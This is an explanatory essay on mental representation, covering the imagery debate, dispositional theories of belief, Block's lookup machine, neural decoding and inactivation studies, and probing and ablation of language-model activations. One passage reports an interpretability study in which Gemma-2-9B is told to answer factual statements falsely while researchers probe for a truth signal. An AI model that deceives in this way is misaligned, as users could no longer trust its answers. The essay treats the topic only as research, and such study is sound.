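Parsimony is one such consideration. If people remember faces and sentences according to the same laws, a single format for both is the simpler hypothesis. If the laws differ, a single-format theory needs special rules for each kind of material. Anderson cites his own work with Paulson, in which interference between memories followed the same principles for faces as for verbal descriptions. But Cooper and Podgorny found that people took no longer to recognise a shape with 24 points than one with 6, whereas matching verbal material does seem to take longer as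 it becomes more complex. A single-format theory could explain this difference only by assuming that people have an efficient matching process but don't use it on words, an assumption Anderson considers absurd. He also doubts the finding, because the wrong answers for the more complicated shapes had more points out of place, so people could have spotted them after checking only a few points.

Parsimony favours a single format, but using several can be more efficient. The programming language LISP can store everything as lists, but a later version, INTERLISP, added arrays for grid-like data and strings for text because lists handled these slowly. By analogy, Anderson found it plausible that people have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Neither parsimony nor efficiency would identify the formats, however. Evidence that people process scenes and sentences differently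 might show that they use two formats without showing that one of them is pictorial.

Anderson thought researchers would need decisive physiological data to determine the format. If they opened the brain and saw a grid of activity in the shape of the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain contained a picture. He thought such a discovery unlikely and found the evidence of his day unhelpful. For example, damage to the right half of the brain tends to impair performance on spatial tasks, but that half could store propositions about visual matters or contain the processes that use them. Picture theorists later pointed to visual areas that preserve the layout of the visual field and often become active when people form mental images. Pylyshyn denies that these findings favour pictures over descriptions.

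### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Anderson sympathises with people who find the difference between two theories almost meaningless once their operations correspond step by step. Some philosophers take a similar attitude to beliefs.

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If someone packs an umbrella, warns her friends and moves the picnic indoors, we can say that she believes it will rain, even if we don't know how her brain stores the forecast. Dennett also thought that if two ways of assigning beliefs to her predicted her behaviour equally well, there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

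Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader view in *Superficialism about Belief* (2020). On this view, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype made up of many dispositions, or tendencies, to act, feel and think in certain ways. Someone who expects rain tends to take an umbrella, but also to feel gloomy about the picnic, mutter about the weather under her breath and conclude that the grass will be wet. Schwitzgebel prefers not to describe belief in terms of stored representations.

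This view fits how people ordinarily talk about belief. If a scan revealed that a friend stores directions as a list rather than a map, nobody would conclude that she had never believed the bakery was on the corner. The view also copes well with people who seem to half-believe something. Moore (2023) criticises the view in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, but describes one such case. Ben gets an email about a closed bridge, groans to his wife, pictures the bridge and works out another way to work. Then he sets off towards the bridge as usual. If believing something means having a sentence stored in a particular place, we have to ask whether the sentence was there when he set off. Schwitzgebel says in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that in such cases it isn't quite right either to say that the person has the belief or to deny it. On this view, once we know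 what Ben would do, think and feel in various situations, there is nothing more to find out about whether he believes that the bridge is closed.

Some participants in the learning experiments were in a similar position. Curran's patients responded faster to a repeating sequence but called it random. A dispositionalist can say that they had one or two of the dispositions relevant to believing that it repeated and lacked most of the others. The patients had many dispositions that nobody tested, but on this view there is no hidden fact about a stored belief for a better test to reveal.

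Critics of dispositionalism object that a belief is supposed to explain behaviour. If believing that it will rain just consists in tending to take an umbrella, complain and so on, the belief seems only to summarise these tendencies. Dispositionalists can reply that something in the brain explains all of them, much as the arrangement of its molecules explains why a glass is fragile. This reply is reasonable, but dispositionalists who give it accept that there are further questions about the mechanism.

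### A machine that looks up its conversation

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine meant to show that no amount of the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. The machine stores every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always gives a sensible answer, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

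In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the machine to defend the view that intelligence depends on how a system processes information. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and be disposed to do so in every situation, yet only one might be intelligent. Block's machine looks up its replies in the way that the multiplying machine looks up each product in a table. Its only record of the conversation is the transcript so far, which makes it close to a limiting case that Anderson mentions, a theory in which the internal representation is a copy of the stimulus. The transcript preserves every distinction that a more intelligent speaker could have drawn.

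Dennett replied that machines of this kind could never exist. If the judge had just 1,000 things to choose from at each of 30 turns, the machine would need replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that could hold such a conversation would have to produce its answers in a way that needs less storage. This is a good defence of behavioural tests, but it relies on a fact about storage as well as on behaviour, much as Anderson relied on efficiency. It also leaves open whether the machine would have beliefs if someone could build it.

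Schwitzgebel's theory allows a more direct answer, because behaviour is only part of the stereotype. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he also includes conscious experience, along with passing cognitive states that he ultimately explains in terms of behaviour and experience. If Block's machine feels no surprise and never talks silently to itself, it lacks many of the dispositions that go with belief, whatever it types, so it isn't a counterexample to his view. But this answer depends on whether the machine is conscious, and we can't determine that from its conversation.

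In a third reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One might add that the machine can discuss umbrellas but never picks one up when it rains. However, a larger table could control a robot's arms and legs, and most people who share Block's reaction to the typing machine would probably react to the robot the same way.

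Even if Block is wrong and the machine does have beliefs, there may still be a fact about their format. Schwitzgebel's view is neutral about internal structure and doesn't deny that there is any. Dennett thought that beliefs were a matter of interpretation, but he still took a side in the imagery debate, rejecting the idea of inner pictures. Anderson's theorem implies that people with different formats could behave alike, not that formats are unreal. As Pylyshyn says of such arguments in general, a claim can have a definite meaning, and be true or false, before anyone knows how to test it.

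A dispositionalist might therefore say that both multiplying machines believe that 7 × 8 is 56, if machines can believe anything, and still accept that they hold this belief in different formats.

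## The view that information must be used to count as represented

Anderson thought that physiological data might one day settle questions that behavioural data could not. Neuroscientists now have far more physiological data than he did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, giving one number every few seconds for each voxel, a block of brain tissue a few millimetres across. Researchers first used these numbers mainly to find which areas became more active during a task. Since about 2001, many have instead studied what they can decode from the pattern across voxels.

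In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, Haynes and Rees (2005) first showed four people a ring of stripes tilted 45° to the left or right while a scanner recorded activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing. They trained a linear classifier on seven sessions of scans and tested it on an eighth. The separate test matters because a classifier that weighs 100 voxels can separate almost any two small sets of scans, even if they differ only by chance. The best single voxel gave about 60% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. With 20 to 50 voxels, the classifier was right about 80% of the time from one two-second measurement, although V1's average activity did not differ between the two tilts.

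Recordings from single neurons support the conclusion that V1 represents the tilt of the stripes, since many V1 cells respond best to a particular orientation. But Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding alone could have shown this. They reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

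### The decoder's dictum

The case for the dictum rests on a similarity between linear classifiers and neurons. If the brain holds information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to extract it. Roughly speaking, a neuron weights its inputs and adds them up, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can extract the tilt in one step, a neuron receiving the same pattern could too. Some neuroscientists define information as "explicitly represented" when a linear combination of neural activities is enough to read it out. They distrust more powerful classifiers because these might extract information that the brain could use only after several more stages of processing.

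Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier is still "informationally greedy", meaning that it will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not anything in the brain responds to it. The argument from neurons shows only that a cell *could* read the information if it had the right inputs and weights. No cell receives a list of blood-oxygen levels, and a classifier's success doesn't show that any cell has the right connections.

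Decoding accuracy can be a misleading guide to what a brain area represents. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond selectively to the direction of visual motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI, their accuracy was 86% for V1 and only 65% for MT. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order.

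Even when an area represents a feature, a classifier may decode it from other signals. V1 cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns too narrow for a typical scan to distinguish. Haynes and Rees suggested that decoding works because each voxel happens to contain slightly more columns of one kind than another. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, attribute it instead to the edge of the picture, where stripes create changes in brightness that depend on their orientation. Their model and fMRI experiments indicate that these edge effects can entirely determine the orientation preferences that a scanner picks up. A classifier could therefore identify the orientation correctly without using the signals from the columns.

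It can also be unclear which feature researchers have decoded. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain responses to living and non-living things. A colleague later finds only the pictures and scans, and sees that the pictures divide into small things and large ones, without realising that all the small things happen to be living and all the large ones non-living. A new classifier, trained to distinguish small from large, succeeds on the same brain responses. A third experimenter could separate size from being alive by adding elephants and teaspoons, but Gessell and colleagues argue that some other category might always fit the data. That is true in principle, but it is also true of behavioural experiments, and each new set of pictures still rules out some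 possibilities.

Gessell and colleagues also describe simulations from *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* in which nearly any voxel could be among the most useful to the classifier. Decoding remains a common way to study what an area "codes". *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026), for example, uses it as a first step in studying visual areas and a network that is active during many tasks.

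### Information that people could not use

In their second experiment, Haynes and Rees flashed tilted stripes for only 17 milliseconds at a time, alternating them with a pattern that made them invisible. After 15 seconds of this, always with the same tilt, the participants said which way they thought the stripes had leaned. They were right 50.3% of the time. A classifier using 100 voxels from V1 was right about 57% of the time.

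There were only four participants, but the repetition gave them many chances to glimpse the stripes. Their V1 evidently carried information that they could not use to answer the question. Haynes and Rees describe this as an unconscious representation. A critic of the dictum would say only that V1 carried the information, since the experiment does not show that any other part of the brain used it.

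The information may still have had other effects. In earlier experiments, stripes too fine to see produced aftereffects that depended on their orientation. This suggests that the visual system responds to some orientations that people can't report, so if people don't use information for one task, that doesn't show that their brains never use it.

The same gap can appear with things people see clearly. Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023), in *Visual Representations*, describe a study by Moshel and colleagues in which participants could not tell real faces from realistic computer-generated ones. Electrical recordings from their scalps nevertheless distinguished the two about 170 milliseconds after the faces appeared.

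One way to look for information that the brain uses is to compare brain activity during correct answers and mistakes. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes information available to an experimenter from information that the rest of the cortex receives. It discusses an experiment by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) in which people sorted shapes into categories during a scan. Williams and colleagues could decode the category from early visual areas whether the answer was right or wrong. They could decode it from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising objects, only when the answer was right.

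This suggests that responses depended more directly on the pattern in the later area. It doesn't show that the information in the early areas went unused, because later areas get much of their information from earlier ones. If a mistake arises after the early stage, the early pattern will look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Reduced attention on some trials could also explain the difference in the later area, by making both the pattern and the answer worse.

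### Switching an area off

Experimenters can test more directly in animals whether information is used. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from two monkeys that watched a moving pattern for about a second and then reported the pattern's direction by looking at one of two targets. They compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons fire increasingly fast as evidence builds up for looking at a particular target. Many researchers thought LIP neurons added up the evidence from MT.

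Katz and colleagues measured how closely a neuron's activity followed the monkey's choices using a statistic called choice probability. It compares trials on which the monkey saw exactly the same motion but gave different answers. The experimenter pairs each trial on which the monkey made the choice the neuron favours with each trial on which it made the other choice. Choice probability is the proportion of pairs in which the neuron fired more on the trial with the favoured choice. For example, if the neuron fired 12 and 15 times before favoured choices and 10 and 14 times before the others, it fired more in three of the four pairs, which gives 0.75. A neuron unrelated to the choice would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

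Katz and colleagues then injected a drug that silences neurons. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion direction by 68.5%. Silencing part of LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because when the monkeys could look at either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. So the area with the stronger correlation seemed to matter much less for the decision. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's activity may reflect feedback from decisions made elsewhere. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* similarly warns that choice probabilities can arise from signals sent back to a neuron, rather than from the neuron's influence on the choice.

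Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, challenged this result. They silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP as Katz's study had, in one hemisphere of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. During the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other one was. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. The bias was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received the same drug as Katz's.

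Other neurons had apparently taken over. If so, Katz and colleagues may have missed a brief effect, or silenced so little of LIP that its remaining neurons compensated at once. They had checked for compensation within and across sessions and found none, but those checks would have missed very fast compensation. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a brain area can contribute to behaviour without being necessary for it.

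Jeurissen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that LIP affects choices than that it adds up evidence about motion. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere biased the monkeys against one side but did not consistently change their sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues expected this, because the other hemisphere's LIP still had the evidence for both choices. But silencing LIP could also produce a bias just by making the monkeys less likely to look toward one side, as in Katz's free-choice task.

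Researchers are now combining the two methods. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026), researchers recorded from MT while two monkeys judged motion, and from V4, another visual area, while two others judged shapes. They calculated choice probabilities from local field potentials, voltage changes produced by many cells around an electrode, before and after silencing nearby neurons. This let them separate signals that contributed to the choice from signals that merely accompanied it, and they found that signals from different sources appeared in different frequency bands.

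### Changing the answer

Silencing MT makes monkeys worse at judging motion, but it doesn't show that MT's activity means "rightward" or "leftward" to the rest of the brain. The monkeys might do badly just because a necessary part of the visual system is missing. Electrical stimulation is a better test because it can make neurons signal a direction that isn't in the picture.

MT is well suited to this because neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe experiments in which a weak current through such a cluster made monkeys more likely to report that dots were moving in the cluster's preferred direction. If the current had merely disrupted processing, the monkeys would have made more errors in both directions. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulation also made monkeys decide faster when they chose the preferred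 direction and more slowly when they chose the opposite one.

This meets the requirement for causal use, because changing the state altered behaviour in the way its content predicts. However, the current can spread to connected areas, an objection Katz and colleagues raise to an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP also influenced decisions. The same objection applies to MT, but silencing MT neurons with a drug also had a large effect. That effect was specific, since the monkeys' performance recovered when Katz and colleagues moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected. The case for MT is strong because several kinds of evidence agree, including the preferences of its individual neurons.

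### Distance from the boundary

Because scientists can rarely stimulate or silence a chosen group of neurons in a healthy person, Ritchie and colleagues propose improving decoding itself. Under their proposal, a classifier should predict how people behave, and do so in a way that follows a plausible psychological theory of how they decide. Researchers who use probes on artificial neural networks don't have the same limitation, since they can change any activation.

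A linear classifier divides all possible patterns into two groups along a boundary. For voxel activities v₁ to vₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold t, a pattern's distance from that boundary is

distance = |w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ − t| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose a classifier multiplies the activities of two voxels by 3 and −4 and labels a picture "animal" if the sum is above 0. A picture's distance from the boundary is the size of this sum divided by 5, the length of the weight vector. A picture of a dog that produces activities of 5 and 1 is 2.2 from the boundary, while a picture of a starfish that produces 3 and 2 is only 0.2 away. The classifier labels both as animals, but a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts that people will take longer over the starfish because the evidence for it is weaker.

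Carlson and Ritchie tested this with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. People did respond faster to pictures whose patterns were farther from the boundary. The test can also distinguish between areas. Robinson and colleagues report that Grootswagers and others could use activity all along the brain's main pathway for recognising objects to decode whether an object was animate, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times only in the pathway's later areas.

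Ritchie and colleagues argue that when this works, the information is unlikely to be in a format the brain can't use, because the researchers are using that format to predict behaviour. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation. One area could determine the response and send an exact copy of its activity to a second area that has no influence on the response. Distances would then predict reaction times equally well in both areas, but silencing the second would not affect the response. Katz and colleagues thought they had found something like this in LIP. An unclear picture could also produce a weak pattern in one area and, through a different area, a slow response. Ritchie and colleagues say that the results so far are not enough to establish what the brain represents.

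### Information that a scan misses

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an area lacks information because a classifier can't detect it. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. The study used pictures of five men, each from five angles, according to Neuroskeptic's blog post *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* (2015).

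Dubois and colleagues could decode the viewing angle from fMRI in all of these areas, as the neurons' responses would suggest. They could not decode which man the monkey was looking at, even in the areas towards the front, where the neurons carried a lot of information about identity. In one area, AL, the neurons carried both kinds of information, but fMRI revealed only the angle.

They attribute the difference to where the neurons lie. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons, half of which fire strongly for one man and half for another. If the two kinds are thoroughly mixed, the total activity will be about the same whichever man appears. Neurons that fire most strongly for the same angle, however, are more likely to lie together, so some voxels become more active for one angle than for another. The brain can still use the mixed neurons, because the cells that receive their signals connect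 to particular neurons, not to whole voxels.

### Is use part of what a representation is?

Everyone in this debate can agree that in Haynes and Rees's experiment, V1 carried information about the tilt of the invisible stripes, and that people could not use it to answer the question about the tilt. They may still disagree about whether V1 *represented* the tilt, because some think use is part of what makes a state a representation, while others think it is only evidence that a representation exists.

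The strongest reason to require use is that a signal can carry information about a great many things. If carrying information were enough, the signals leaving your eye when you look at your grandmother and her dog would represent her face, the dog's breed and everything else that a good enough computer could work out from them. Ritchie and colleagues therefore count a state as a representation only if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly held that a representation must have the function of carrying its information.

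Requiring use also makes sense of how representations explain behaviour and how they can be wrong. When a current in MT makes a monkey report rightward motion, we can explain its answer by saying that the stimulated neurons signalled "right". If the dots were moving left, the signal was wrong and caused the monkey to answer incorrectly. By contrast, if nothing in the brain responds to a pattern, saying what the pattern is about doesn't help to explain anything the animal does.

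Robinson and colleagues use "representation" more broadly, for any neural pattern associated with a particular state, though they note that others consider relevance to behaviour essential. Gessell and colleagues call this kind of usage the weak sense of representation, in which a state explains something just by varying with what it refers to, as opposed to the strong sense, in which it explains something through its content. The weak sense is convenient because neuroscientists can describe what they have decoded before they know what it does.

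Requiring use also faces a more principled objection. Someone may memorise a telephone number and never use it. It seems odd to say that she never represented the number, or that she would have begun to represent it only when she picked up the phone. A defender of the use condition can answer that the information only has to be *usable*. She could have dialled the number at any time, whereas the participants in Haynes and Rees's experiment couldn't have named the tilt.

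This weaker condition is more plausible, but its boundary is less clear. Jeurissen's monkeys overcame the loss of part of LIP within a few hundred trials, perhaps because their brains began to draw on information elsewhere that had little influence on their choices before. Whether that information was already usable when the session began depends on what "usable" means. If it means "usable with a little practice", the information probably was usable, but then much of what a classifier finds might count too. If it means "usable through connections that already work", the condition excludes more, and researchers have to find those connections before they can say what is represented.

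## Does a feature found by a probe do anything in the network?

In artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether the network uses the information that a probe extracts. For years, though, many studies used only a probe and took its high accuracy as evidence that the network used the information. This inference is close to the decoder's dictum in neuroscience.

### Is the probe doing the work?

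One early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations represent each word in its context. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

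Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but it could memorise almost any labelling, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

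Considering selectivity can also change which layer of a network seems to hold some information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

The measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are a poor match for real language, because the best way to solve one is to memorise each word's label. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the language model's weights were random, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the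 probe. Researchers still use control tasks as a baseline. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the network may not use a property just because its representation encodes it.

### Information a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version, every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. For networks trained on the same amount of unrestricted text, the range was 80% to 83%.

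Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network's input. The networks started with embeddings already trained on other text. When they started with random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%, still better than guessing.

Ravichander and colleagues got a cleaner result with an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained one considerably better than chance. The probe did less well on networks with fewer units. Training does not force a network with spare capacity to discard irrelevant information.

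Information may also matter more at one stage of training than at another. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) took 19 snapshots of two language models during training and measured how concentrated the models' sensitivity to small changes was in the directions that a probe had found. For parts of speech, this concentration peaked early and then declined, although the probe's selectivity did not decline with it. Probing only the finished model would not reveal this change.

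### Removing what the probe finds

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They fit a linear probe for the property and then subtract from the activations whatever the probe responds to. For a list of activations h and a probe with weights w, the result is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

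where w·h is the probe's weighted sum and w·w is the sum of its squared weights. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and 3, and the probe's weights are 1 and 2. Then w·h is 7 and w·w is 5, so the method subtracts 1.4 times the weights, leaving −0.4 and 0.2. The probe's weighted sum is now −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. It comes to 0 for every other input too, so this probe can no longer distinguish anything.

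Another probe might still find the property in a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore fit a new probe to the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe barely outperforms always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the remaining activations. For comparison, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its last layer holds 768 activations for each word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before they removed anything.

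| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
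| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much damage removing the property did. But six cases are too few to establish much about a correlation, and the removals differed in size, from 22 to 738 directions. For grammatical relations, removing random directions did nearly as much harm as removing the ones the probes had found. Elazar and colleagues accept that they can't rank the properties by importance.

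The phrase boundaries are better evidence. A probe could identify the beginning of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. But that result applies only to the last layer. In experiments that hid the word being predicted, removing phrase boundaries harmed predictions most in the middle layers. BERT may use them there and no longer need them by the last layer.

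### Matching brackets

Nobody knows exactly what information is needed to predict English words, so it's hard to say which properties a network should use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where the required property is clear. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with 20 or more types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to use the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

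For each position in the string, a transformer keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. Each layer also has an attention step, which copies information from some positions to others. The network computes a "query" and a "key" for every position from the residual stream, and the better one position's query matches another's key, the more information flows between them. These networks had two layers, with one attention step in each. They were nearly always right, even when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

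Sharma and colleagues looked for two other quantities that describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example above. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. Probes could decode both, though not precisely. In the basic network, the correlation between decoded and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The second layer's attention identified the matching bracket without a probe, putting at least 98% of its weight there, compared with about 1.3% under an even spread.

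Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Removing the two main distance directions, out of 64, had no effect either, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the eight main distance directions lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the single attention link from the closing position to the matching bracket, accuracy on distant brackets fell by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

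A further experiment by Sharma and colleagues complicates this apparently clean separation between information that the network uses and information that is merely there. When they removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, instead of from the residual stream, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The same directions evidently help the network find the right bracket. However, they did not compare this with removing random directions from the queries and keys, so general damage may account for some of the drop.

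Timing may explain why the two experiments disagree. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has already retrieved the bracket, so removing depth and distance there would be too late to affect the retrieval. If this is right, the network does use these directions, but only briefly and before the point where the ablation removed them.

These networks are tiny, with about 135,000 adjustable weights in the basic version, and the task depends on retrieving one symbol. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network of the same size that made verbs agree with their subjects in simple sentences. They note that the separation might be weaker in tasks that combine several pieces of information.

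### A probe for truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger network, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model Google released in 2024. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded its activations just before it replied "True" or "False". A linear probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

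They then broke the probe's direction into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation f that varies with the input. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₙ(w·dₙ)

with 16,384 features in this case. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. The other used the model's sensitivity, meaning how much its preference for "True" over "False" changed when they slightly changed the feature's activation. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

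Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 such features changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with removal changing 12.2% of answers for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

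Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something along that direction, although the paper's title suggests that it ignored what the probe had picked up. Ranking features only by their alignment with the probe's weights failed to find the important ones because it ignores how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both alignment and activation, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the entire direction. Only three of those features were among the top 16 by alignment.

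It is less clear what these features represent. In one test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features carry a signal for truth. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change in that direction. Removing the features changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, which is a real difference but a smaller one than in the raw counts.

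The model had also been told to lie. If the features meant "this statement is true" and the model lied by reversing its answer, removing them should have pushed it towards "True". Instead it moved towards "False", which would be expected if the features simply favoured saying "True". But the model said "True" to 89% of statements, so it wasn't reliably reversing its answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

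### Replacing a feature instead of removing it

An intervention that swaps one value for another is a better test of content. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied facts such as Paris being part of France or a dolphin being a cetacean, and found a direction in the activations for each category. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then assigned "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

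In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this made the new answer rank above the old one 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. Outranking the old answer is a fairly lenient standard, and the new answer ranked first among all the options in only 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. Still, these directions clearly affect the model's answers in the way their content predicts.

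Editing a place's country sometimes changed its region and continent too. After Sakata and colleagues moved the Israeli city of Tiberias to Morocco, for example, the model also placed it in Northern Africa and in Africa. Among places that the edit should have moved to another continent, the country changed 30% of the time and the continent 63%, so the continent must often have changed when the country did not. This suggests that the model does not always work out the continent from the country.

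The same method worked less well in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. There, Sakata and colleagues could decode an organism's category 80% of the time but change it only 12% of the time. Either the model makes little use of those directions or the edit altered them in the wrong way.

### How interventions mislead

An ablation may leave some of the information behind. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested for this by training separate probes to examine BERT's activations after an intervention. They scored completeness, which is how thoroughly the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changed other properties (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity). The target property was whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. At its best setting, the repeated projection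 used in amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness. A related method uses the same classifiers but shifts the activations to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, instead of erasing the difference. It scored 1.00 for completeness, with slightly lower selectivity (0.72 against 0.78).

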